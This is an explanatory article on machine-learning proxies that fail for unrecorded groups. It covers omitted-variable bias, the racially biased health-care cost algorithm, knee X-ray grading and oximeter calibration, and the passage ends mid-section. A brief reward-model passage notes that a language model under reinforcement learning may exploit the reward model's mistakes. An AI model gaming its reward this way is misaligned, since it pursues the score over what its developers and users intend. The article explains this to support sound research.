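# Objectives that are right on average and wrong for a group the system cannot see

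## Targets, proxies and groups the data do not record

Most machine-learning systems learn to predict a recorded label or maximise a recorded reward. The people who build them usually care about something that nobody has recorded, such as how ill a patient is or how well an applicant would do in a job. They use the recorded quantity as a proxy because it is available and tends to rise and fall with what they care about. A proxy can be right on average across a population and still be consistently too high or too low for one group. If the data do not record who belongs to that group, an ordinary accuracy figure will not show the error.

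### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical hospital, managers want to offer extra care to their sickest patients. They know what each patient cost but not how many illnesses each has. Spending is $1,000 per illness for 900 of the 1,000 patients and $600 per illness for the other 100, say because they live far from the clinic and skip appointments. The number of illnesses per patient is distributed the same way in both groups, so spending averages $960 per illness. An analyst who knows that figure can divide each patient's spending by it to get an illness score. The average score across all 1,000 patients equals their average number of illnesses.

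| | The 900 | The 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per illness | $1,000 | $600 |
| Score per illness | 1.042 | 0.625 |
| Error in the score | about 4% high | 37.5% low |
| Illnesses needed to score 4 | 4 | 7 |

The errors cancel in the total because the group with the small error is nine times the size of the group with the large error, but they do not cancel for any individual patient. If the programme admits everyone who scores at least 4, a patient in the larger group qualifies with four illnesses, which give a score of 4.17. A patient in the smaller group needs seven, because six give only 3.75.

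The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to achieve, here extra care for the sickest. Often nobody measures it directly. The *proxy* is the recorded quantity used in its place as label, target or reward, here spending. The *hidden group* is the people (or, in other settings, the inputs) for whom the proxy or the model fails and whose membership is not in the data the system receives, here the 100. The *missing variable* is the unrecorded fact that would explain why the proxy differs from the goal for them, here distance from the clinic. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses real American predictors of this kind, which rank patients by the cost of their care.

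### An invalid target and a missing input

The hospital's score has an *invalid target*, which is a proxy that misstates the goal for a group, so that even predicting it perfectly fails that group. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) recommend the Oracle Test for spotting such targets. Chouldechova and colleagues proposed this thought experiment in work on child-welfare screening. One imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. For the hospital, a perfect forecast of spending would still score the 100 patients 37.5% too low.

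Predicting spending more accurately can even do harm here. A crude model whose only input is a symptom checklist that reflects illness equally well in both groups cannot tell the groups apart, so it predicts spending at the common rate of $960 per illness. Dividing by $960 then gives a fair estimate of illness for everybody. Adding last year's spending or the patient's postcode improves the spending predictions by lowering them towards $600 per illness for the 100, which also lowers those patients' illness scores.

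*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, states, "A poor target variable cannot be ironed out with additional data." It also warns that fairness criteria that rely on the target become meaningless or misleading when the discrimination lies in the target itself. A perfect spending model makes no errors about spending in either group, so it would pass a fairness test that compares error rates.

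A *missing input* is a different fault. Suppose nurses count everyone's illnesses correctly, so the label is right, but a model has to predict the count from age alone. If the 100 have two more illnesses than other patients of the same age, the model will predict too few for them, however many patients it trains on and however flexible it is. Replacing the label would not help, because it is already correct. The hospital has to collect the missing variable, or something closely tied to it, and give it to the model. This is nearly the opposite of the advice for the spending score, where adding inputs made the problem worse and the label had to be replaced. Both faults can occur together, and then the model will still mispredict for the group after the label is replaced, because it lacks the input.

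Guerdan and colleagues similarly split the work into measurement, which means choosing a recorded proxy for the unobserved outcome, and prediction, which means fitting a model to that proxy. The standard check in machine learning, accuracy on data held back from training, tests only the prediction step, because the held-back data contain the same proxy. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with algorithmic help and found that 66 treated the proxy and the outcome as the same thing.

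Who can notice the failure also depends on where the variable is missing. Sometimes it is missing only from the model's inputs. This is common with race and gender, which a developer may have on file but be legally unable to use in the deployed model. The developer can still compute errors for each group and use the variable to build a better label. If the training data also lack the variable, nobody can use those data to fit a correction for the group, but a separate sample that records the variable would reveal the failure. If the evaluation data lack it as well, developers can measure only the average, which is perfect in the hospital example.

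The second and third of these gaps are hard to avoid in text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that a passage rarely records who wrote or labelled it. A language model also loses some of what a human reader would notice when it compresses the passage into a list of numbers. They argue that such gaps make estimates of performance on a new population too optimistic, and that models trained to adjust for the visible differences between populations can remain brittle.

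### What leaving out a variable does

The algebra is short. Suppose the true relationship is

Y = a + bX + cG + e

where Y is the outcome, X is a recorded input, G is 1 for members of the hidden group and 0 for everyone else, and e is noise with mean zero that is uncorrelated with X and G. An analyst who has no record of G fits a straight line to X alone. The least-squares slope of that line is Cov(X,Y)/Var(X). Putting the true relationship in place of Y gives

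slope = [b Var(X) + c Cov(X,G)] / Var(X) = b + cd, with d = Cov(X,G)/Var(X).

The extra term, cd, is the *omitted-variable bias*, the error in an estimated relationship that comes from leaving out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with an included one. Here d is the slope from regressing G on X. The bias is zero if G has no effect on the outcome (c = 0) or no correlation with the input (d = 0).

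Statisticians call the general version Cochran's formula. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the statistician David Cox credited it to a 1938 paper by Cochran, who had credited Fisher's 1925 work.

Griliches (1977), in *Estimating the Returns to Schooling*, applied the formula to wages, with years of schooling as X and "ability" as the omitted variable. Among 1,362 young American men, an extra year of schooling went with a rise of 0.022 in the logarithm of hourly wages for men of the same age. Adding IQ to the equation lowered the figure to 0.014, so the omission had added 0.008. When Griliches held work experience constant instead of age, the figures were 0.065 without IQ and 0.059 with it. The absolute bias was similar in both versions, but it fell from over a third of the estimate to under a tenth. Griliches concluded that an estimate of this relative bias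 does not carry over easily from one data set or equation to another.

The case d = 0 is where an economist can relax and a patient cannot. Let p be the hidden group's share of the population. With d = 0 the fitted slope is b, which is correct, and the intercept settles at a + cp, since the line has to pass through the averages. The prediction for a person with input X is therefore a + cp + bX. The true mean for a member of the group is a + c + bX. The gap between them is

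c + a + bX − (a + cp + bX) = c(1 − p).

Everyone outside the group gets a prediction that is too high by cp (taking c as positive), and the two errors average to zero across the whole population. In the version of the hospital example with a correct label, c is 2 illnesses and p is 0.1. If age is unrelated to group membership, the model predicts on average 1.8 too few illnesses for the 100 people in the group and 0.2 too many for the 900 outside it. The mean squared error rises by 0.36 overall and by 3.24 within the group. As the group gets smaller, its error approaches c, while its effect on the overall mean squared error approaches zero.

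When d is not zero, the same algebra gives the group an average error of c(1 − p)(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between X and G. An input that partly reveals membership therefore reduces the group's average error, through the bias in the slope. With r = 0.5, the shortfall drops from 1.8 illnesses to 1.35. Members whose X is typical of the group get this benefit, while those with an untypical X get less of it or none. Outsiders whose X resembles the group's also get the adjustment, although they don't need it.

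*Long Story Short* (2021) generalises the formula for omitted-variable bias from linear models to machine-learning models. The bias is still a product of two gaps: how much the omitted variable would change the prediction of the outcome, and how much it would change the weights that define the quantity being estimated. Lin and colleagues use this structure to set an upper limit on how badly a language model could do on a new population. The strength of the omitted variables cannot be estimated from the data, so an analyst has to assume a plausible range for it, using observed variables as a benchmark. This gives a worst case but does not identify who is in the group.

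Omitting a variable can also distort a finding about a group whose membership is recorded. Sackett, Laczo and Lippe (2003), in *Differential prediction and the use of multiple predictors*, tested whether one regression line served all races in 79 pairings of a personality measure with a measure of job performance, using US Army data. With the personality measure as the only predictor, the intercept differed by race in 45 pairings and the slope in 7. Adding a general aptitude score changed the conclusion about the intercept in 32 pairings and about the slope in 3. An apparent group difference may therefore reflect a predictor missing from the equation.

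Three disciplines studied the problem for different reasons. Econometricians wanted to estimate the slope correctly. *Omitted Variable Bias and Cross Section Regression* credits Theil with developing and popularising the bias formula in 1957 and 1971, and Griliches's first published paper built on Theil's work. Test validators wanted fair predictions. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace their effort to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which the psychologist T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if it made "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for a subgroup. That error is the c(1 − p) above. Cleary's data did not record students' race, so she had to work it out by hand from an admissions office, a list kept by the civil-rights organisation NAACP and class photographs. In the 1970s Thorndike objected that such analyses treated the outcome, such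 as college grades, as a perfectly unbiased measure, which is the concern about invalid targets. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem last, mostly after investigations of deployed systems, and Jacobs and Wallach introduced the vocabulary of measurement from the social sciences.

### Label validity and the second measure

*Label validity* is how well a recorded label measures what its users think it measures. Social scientists call the thing they want to measure a construct, and the procedure for measuring it an operationalisation. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is one way to operationalise it, but income understates the status of an artist with a large inheritance and no salary. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms in the fairness literature come from treating a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing. They add that validity is a matter of degree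 and that no single test can establish it.

The easiest check is to repeat the measurement and see whether the result changes. The British benefits system Universal Credit calculated a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month window. Human Rights Watch reported that a claimant whose employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. The hidden group is people with two paydays in one window, which is not a familiar demographic category, and the missing variable is the period each payment covers. Jacobs and Wallach note that the developers could have caught the fault by moving the start of the window and checking that the income stayed the same.

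Repeating a measurement will not reveal a label that is wrong in the same way every time. An analyst needs a second measure of the same construct, and has to compare the two within groups as well as overall. On dating websites, for example, both men and women overstate their height, but Toma and colleagues found that men do so more often and by more. Stated height surely still correlates well with measured height, and a single correlation would hide the difference between men and women. In the hospital example, a nurse could count the illnesses of a few dozen patients who live near the clinic and a few dozen who live far away. Among patients with four illnesses, those nearby would have a score of 4.17 and those far away a score of 2.5.

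The second measure must not share the first one's flaw. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with another poorly validated measure gives "a false sense of security". If the hospital had checked spending against the number of clinic visits, the two would have agreed well, because patients who skip appointments are low on both. A circular definition guarantees this kind of agreement. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) grades how well research papers validate their measures, and its scoring scheme gives full credit only to a paper that defines its construct independently of the data set and the measuring procedure. A paper that defines toxicity as whatever a particular classifier labels toxic would not get full credit.

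Analysts can also test whether a score tracks something it should not. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) observes that a model can predict a proxy well because both reflect something else, such as past discrimination. Coston's test needs one outcome that the score should not predict, such as race, and at least one acceptable proxy for the goal. It recalibrates the score separately for each outcome and compares the prediction losses. The score passes only if the data reject the hypothesis that it predicts the outcome it should not predict at least as well as the acceptable proxies. A failure is formally inconclusive, but Coston recommends that developers reconsider their choice of target if the score still fails with more data.

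Coston tried this on a model that predicts first-year law-school grades from admission-test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender and failed for race. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with race, but only 0.22 with the first-year grades it was trained to predict and 0.29 with passing the bar exam. However, the failure may be partly due to the racial imbalance in the data. Because 93% of the applicants are coded as white, even a constant guess gets a log loss of about 0.25 on race, compared with 0.69 on an outcome that splits the class in half, and recalibration does not remove this advantage. A version of the model trained to strip out race also failed, even though its predictions correlated less with race than with any of the acceptable outcomes, as one would expect if the imbalance mattered. A more basic limit for hidden groups is that the test needs data on the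 forbidden outcome, so it can catch a model that tracks race only where race has been recorded.

### Reward models

For much of what a language model does there is no natural label at all, so developers ask people to compare. An *annotator*, a person who labels examples or compares responses for training, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A *reward model* then learns to give each response a score that accounts for the choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual assumption, the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

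P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same amount to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so only the differences between scores are *identifiable*, meaning recoverable in principle from unlimited data of this kind.

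The scores then become the language model's objective. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point because, as Liu and colleagues explain, it may otherwise drift into exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Both faults from the hospital can recur here. The annotators' choices are a proxy for how good a response is, and the proxy may be invalid for some users. The standard reward model also receives only the prompt and the response, so anything else that shaped a choice, including who the annotator was, is *hidden context*. If one response wins nine comparisons out of ten, the fitted difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, whether every annotator picks the other response one time in ten or one annotator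 in ten always picks it.

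## Health-care cost as a measure of medical need

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes give patients more contact with nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to rank the candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

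*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these tools at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the tool's inputs, the label its developer had chosen, its scores for primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015, and the patients' later health records and bills. Outsiders rarely get all of this for a commercial product. The main sample consisted of insured patients, 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White.

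Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the patient's primary-care doctor received further information and decided whether the programme would help.

The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. As a proxy for need, it predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer said that cost is an efficient summary of need, available in many data sets and usable without cleaning. The developer had deliberately left race out of the inputs, so Black patients were a group hidden from the software. The researchers could identify them because the hospital's records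 included patients' self-reported race.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

A count of conditions does not measure their severity, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers calculated from earlier clinical studies that gaps of this size correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

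They then used a simulation to estimate how the gap affected places in the programme. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. The simulation compared a White patient above that line with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. It repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

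The 46.5% describes the size of the gap and is not a forecast of what better software would achieve, because the simulation uses illnesses that doctors recorded after the software had produced its score, which no predictor could have known at the time. The simulation also reassigns places only from White patients to Black patients, although some White patients below the cutoff were presumably sicker than some above it. When the same researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions directly, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top group.

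### Why the usual checks missed it

A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score later have the same average outcome in both groups. This score was nearly calibrated for cost. At the median score, care over the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059, respectively. An auditor who compared predicted and actual costs by race would have found little to object to.

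The score was well calibrated for cost but poorly calibrated for health because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Suppose spending is proportional to the number of conditions, at k dollars per condition for White patients and a smaller m for Black patients. If the score is perfectly calibrated for cost, both groups have the same average cost, S, at any given score. White patients with that score then average S/k conditions and Black patients S/m, so the Black patients have k/m times as many conditions. A ratio of 4.8 to 3.8 would mean spending per condition was 21% lower for Black patients. Real spending is not proportional to the number of conditions, but the difference was still large. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions.

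Comparing the groups' total costs would not have revealed the problem either, because Black patients cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. An earlier summary of the work, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), explains that Black patients had more illness, with 1.90 active conditions on average against 1.20, and this raised their costs. But lower spending at the same level of illness offset much of the increase.

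Even a check against health can look reassuring if it uses only the overall average. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. They used synthetic records that the original researchers had released to imitate the hospital's data, so the results do not describe real patients. The score predicted 1.35 conditions on average, and the records contained 1.36. But when they sorted the records into groups with similar medical histories, the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions for the sickest third and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many for the four healthier groups.

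Part of the racial gap arose because the score understated severe illness in everyone, and the sickest third contained 49% of the Black patients' records compared with 33% of the White patients'. The rest arose between patients with similar histories. Within the sickest third, the score understated illness by 0.61 more conditions for Black patients than for White patients.

### Why spending was lower at equal need

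Lack of insurance cannot explain the difference, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues offer two broad explanations from earlier research. The first is poverty, which is more common among Black patients. Poorer people may live further from a clinic, lack transport, be unable to leave work or children, or know less about when to seek care.

The other cause is the relationship between Black patients and the health system. Doctors may discriminate against Black patients or perceive their pain differently. Patients may distrust doctors, which some studies trace to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The best evidence the paper cites is a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care they were offered.

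Black patients also had a different mix of spending, with lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if many of them were treated late. The study does not measure how much each explanation contributes. The missing variable in this case is a set of facts about access and trust, and race is only a rough marker for it.

### Adding race as an input

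*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) used the synthetic records to test whether a model that fails for a group it cannot identify improves when it can identify the group. The first model predicted spending without using race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, White patients had higher actual spending than Black patients, so judged by cost alone, Black patients' scores were too high relative to White patients' scores. Adding race made spending equal at that threshold but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

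Race had the same effect here as the postcode in the hypothetical hospital. It lowered the predicted cost for Black patients to match the lower spending on them, so they had to be sicker than before to reach the same score.

Unlike this model, the commercial score was already close to calibrated for cost without race, perhaps because detailed past spending carried much of the same information. Black patients cost about 3% more than White patients at the median score and 4% more in the top 5%. If those differences were real, adding race would have raised Black patients' scores slightly, but by far too little to make up for a 26% difference in illness.

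Race can be a useful input when the target is sound. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a risk model that relied on family history, which the data under-reported more often for Black participants. Without race as an input, the model underestimated their risk. Adding race improved its calibration and raised the Black share of the people it placed in the top half of risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues advise developers to decide on the target before debating inputs.

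### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the choice of target by training three models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, excluding race from the inputs, and evaluating them on the remaining third. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

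| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. The new group accounted for a smaller share of total spending, but its share of avoidable costs barely changed, from 18.7% to 18.2%. A hospital that wanted to prevent expensive emergencies would therefore have lost little by switching. If that was its only aim, the avoidable-cost label would have been a better choice than either of these.

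Modenesi and colleagues found a similar effect in the synthetic records. Training a model on chronic conditions instead of cost reduced the Black–White gap in prediction error by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. It also removed a gap between women and men, which the original study had not examined. The cost model had overestimated women's conditions relative to men's by 0.73.

Doctors decided about most of the patients the score flagged, but they did little to correct it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection at the same rates within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have produced 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on practical matters such as where a patient's doctor worked, so the comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgement.

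The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in that data set had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the software's inputs and training procedure but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

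The figure needs some care because it comes from a development exercise, and the researchers described a release to customers as a goal for a later round. It also measures success by chronic conditions, which are close to what the new label was built to include, so some improvement was to be expected. *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, an account of a talk by Obermeyer published by the American health-care accreditation body NCQA, describes the software as retrained to predict health, although the new label still included cost.

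### Is the new label good enough?

A chronic condition enters the records only if a clinician diagnoses it. If barriers to care keep Black patients undiagnosed, the true gap at the 97th percentile is larger than the recorded one (4.8 conditions against 3.8), and a model trained on recorded conditions will still underestimate their needs. In the playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues concede this and add that blood pressure and laboratory values are also available only for patients who come in.

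Missing laboratory values could bias the comparison in either direction. If Black patients tended to reach a clinic only once their diabetes was severe, those with test results would be sicker on average than Black patients in general, and the comparison would exaggerate the gap. The playbook recommends comparing as many different measures of health as possible, but all of these depend to some extent on patients visiting a clinic.

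No statistical procedure removes the need for a better measure to check cost against. Modenesi and colleagues note that their audit worked only because a better outcome than cost was available. The method of Mhasawade and colleagues needs at least one unbiased proxy to expose a biased one, and they leave open what to do when there is none.

A separate objection is that the programme may not help the sickest patients most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit is a causal problem, which requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without a place. Health systems avoid this by assuming that greater need means greater benefit, and the study makes the same assumption. It could easily be wrong for individuals. Someone with six well-managed conditions may gain less from a nurse's attention than someone whose only condition is badly managed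 diabetes, but a count of conditions ranks the first patient higher.

Care management works mainly by preventing crises, which is a reason to predict avoidable cost rather than chronic conditions, although predicting avoidable cost selected fewer Black patients. Deciding which label is better would take evidence about how the programme affects different patients, ideally from random assignment, and the label experiment provides none.

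The study did not name the software, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group's Optum division. UnitedHealth disputed the goal itself, replying that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That defence holds for a hospital that wants only a budget forecast, and hospitals were buying such tools partly because new contracts made them bear the financial risk of their patients' care. But the programme was supposed to change patients' care. Even if its only purpose were to save money, total cost would be the wrong thing to predict, because much of it is spending that no care manager could prevent.

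### What has happened since 2019

Another developer, the actuarial firm Milliman, soon tested its own products and reported no bias. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, examined two cost models sold for use with Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. They compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of one model's scores, White patients had 21.7 chronic conditions on average and Black patients had 21.5. The other model showed practically no difference.

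Rode and Leida suggest that the models avoid the problem because they do not use past costs and make little use of past procedures. That is plausible. A model without the inputs that reveal low spending cannot easily learn to predict it, as with the hypothetical hospital's symptom checklist. (*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also returns to the care-management case to study which inputs to use when the label is biased.)

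But Milliman's data suggest another explanation. The Black patients in the sample cost $978 a month and the White patients $915, although they had almost the same average number of recorded conditions, 9.4 and 9.3. These averages do not show the lower spending at equal illness that caused the problem in the hospital study, so the models may have had no such gap to reproduce. The Black patients may also have had more undiagnosed illness, which Rode and Leida acknowledge their counts from insurance claims would miss.

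Optum has since introduced Value Connect, which it describes as applying AI to quality measures, patterns of use and risk indicators to find out who needs support. These inputs are broader than cost alone, but a patient's use of services still depends on access to them. The description does not show whether patients with equal scores are equally healthy.

Some health systems have looked for the same fault elsewhere. Obermeyer and colleagues report in the playbook that they repeated their first study with other partners and worked with dozens of organisations in all. One academic medical centre was worried about the Emergency Severity Index, which hospitals use to decide who is seen first. The index relies partly on how many resources a nurse expects a patient to use, which varies with race and insurance as well as urgency. Doctors and nurses listed conditions they would not want to miss,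 and the team looked for those conditions in the records. The index had caught them much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

The playbook describes how an organisation can apply the method routinely. The organisation lists every algorithm it uses and records what each one should predict and what it actually predicts. For each group, it then plots what the algorithm should predict against the algorithm's score. An organisation with no data on race can estimate it from surnames and addresses, which works better for group averages than for individuals.

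Researchers have also tried to compare labels before a model is deployed. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses a metric called AEq, which is based on how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, AEq differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when the label was active chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, differences between races remained. The metric can help people choose between candidate labels, but they still have to come up with a good candidate themselves.

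On 25 October 2019, the day after the study appeared online, New York's financial-services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. In July 2024 the state's financial-services department told insurers to test their AI systems and outside data for unfair discrimination. An insurer that finds a disproportionate effect on a demographic group must look for a less biased alternative, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. The 2024 instructions cover underwriting and pricing, but not the selection of patients for extra care.

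The choice of label has also become an issue in Medicare's risk-adjustment formula, which pays private health plans more for members it predicts will be expensive. If past spending on a group was too low, a formula that predicts spending accurately will keep payments for that group low. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) describes an attempt to correct this by measuring spending disparities between racial and ethnic groups, using them to set fairer spending targets, and developing two algorithms to meet those targets.

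## Knee X-rays and pulse oximeters checked against a second measure

A clinical measurement, like a hospital bill, can mislead about one group of patients. Doctors grade arthritic knees from X-rays, but the grades explain less of Black patients' pain than of other patients' pain. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and many read too high on dark skin. Researchers established this only by comparing the knee grades with patients' own reports of pain, and the oximeter readings with samples of arterial blood.

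### The standard grade for a damaged knee

Radiologists usually grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4, with 2 or more conventionally counted as disease. Kellgren and Lawrence developed it from work on white British populations and published it in 1957. The grade affects treatment. US guidelines for knee replacement call for only some visible damage, but in practice patients with higher grades are more likely to get the operation.

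Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same X-ray grade. According to Stanford HAI, this led some people to wonder whether something outside the knee, such as stress, was making the pain worse. The other possibility is that their knees are more damaged in ways the grade does not capture. The explanations call for different treatments, because surgery and physiotherapy act on the knee and do little about stress.

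Pierson and colleagues tried to separate them in 2021. The philosophical paper *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles out their work because they built an algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity, whereas earlier studies had mostly used algorithms to detect such disparities.

The data covered 4,172 Americans aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Over four years they had repeated X-rays and filled in a questionnaire about pain in each knee, which gave 36,369 observations. The questionnaire scores pain from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning worse pain. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on 2,877 of the patients and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black.

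The network received only the X-ray. Its main target was the pain score, and it also had to predict the standard grade and 18 other features that radiologists look for. Training minimised

(error in pain score)² + λ × (sum of squared errors in the 19 radiological features),

where λ is a weight that the researchers tuned. The second term steers the network towards medically meaningful patterns.

They then estimated how much of the racial gap in pain each severity measure could explain. They regressed the pain score on race and severity together, so the coefficient on race gives the gap between patients whose knees look equally bad by that measure. They did the same for income and education.

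| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at the same standard grade | Gap at the same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and non-Black patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Non-graduates and college graduates | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), and the network's score accounted for 43% (33% to 56%).

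To check their method, the researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the standard grade, and it explained 87% of the variation in that grade. But even a perfect copy of the grade would account for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, so the grade fails the Oracle Test as a measure of painful damage.

### Is reported pain a fair test of the knee?

Reported pain is also a proxy. Two people with identical knees may report different pain because one is poorer, more isolated or under more strain. If Black patients carry more of these burdens, a network trained to predict reported pain could learn to identify Black patients from their X-rays and predict more pain for them. That would shrink the racial gap even if the network had found no damage.

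Pierson and colleagues tested in several ways whether the network was only detecting group membership. Each extra point of pain the network predicted went with 0.94 points of reported pain. After they controlled for race, income and education, the figure was still 0.83, whereas it would have fallen close to zero if the network had detected nothing else. Controls for the clinic, age, sex, body-mass index and other characteristics lowered it to 0.77. The network also predicted pain better than the standard grade did within each racial, income and education group, where detecting group membership doesn't help.

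The most telling check, I think most readers would agree, is the one in which they retrained the network without any Black patients.

That network could not have learned any link between signs of being Black and pain, yet it still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade. Networks trained on equally large mixed samples accounted for 4.9 times as much as the standard grade on average. The researchers credit the improvement to the more diverse training data. This comparison alone cannot show whether the mixed networks learned to recognise damage that is more common in Black patients or partly learned to recognise race, but the results within groups favour the first explanation.

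The network's score also predicted later pain. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at a later visit.

Among patients with equal network scores, 6.1 points of the 10.6-point gap in pain remain, which could reflect causes outside the knee or damage that an X-ray does not show. The network explains only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, and nobody knows exactly which features it uses. Still, the study shows that the grade leaves out something visible on the X-ray, and that this omission matters more for Black patients.

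Using the network's score could change who is considered for surgery. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that requires both severe pain and severe damage. Under this rule, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified when damage was measured by the standard grade. The share rose to 22% when they used the network's score and kept the total number of knees classed as severely damaged the same. They call this analysis speculative because they did not observe surgeons' decisions and no trial has shown that the benefit of surgery depends on how the X-ray looks.

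### How an oximeter turns light into a reading

A pulse oximeter estimates arterial oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. It works in four steps:

1. The device shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light, and haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared.
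2. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light getting through dips with the pulse. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part, which is meant to cancel the effect of skin, bone and other tissue.
3. It divides the red result by the infrared result to get a single ratio, R.
4. It converts R into a percentage with a calibration curve. Manufacturers make the curve by lowering the oxygen of healthy volunteers and matching the values of R to measurements of their arterial blood.

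A common textbook approximation to the curve is

reading = 110 − 25R.

An R of 0.5 gives a reading of 97.5%, and an R of 1 gives 85%.

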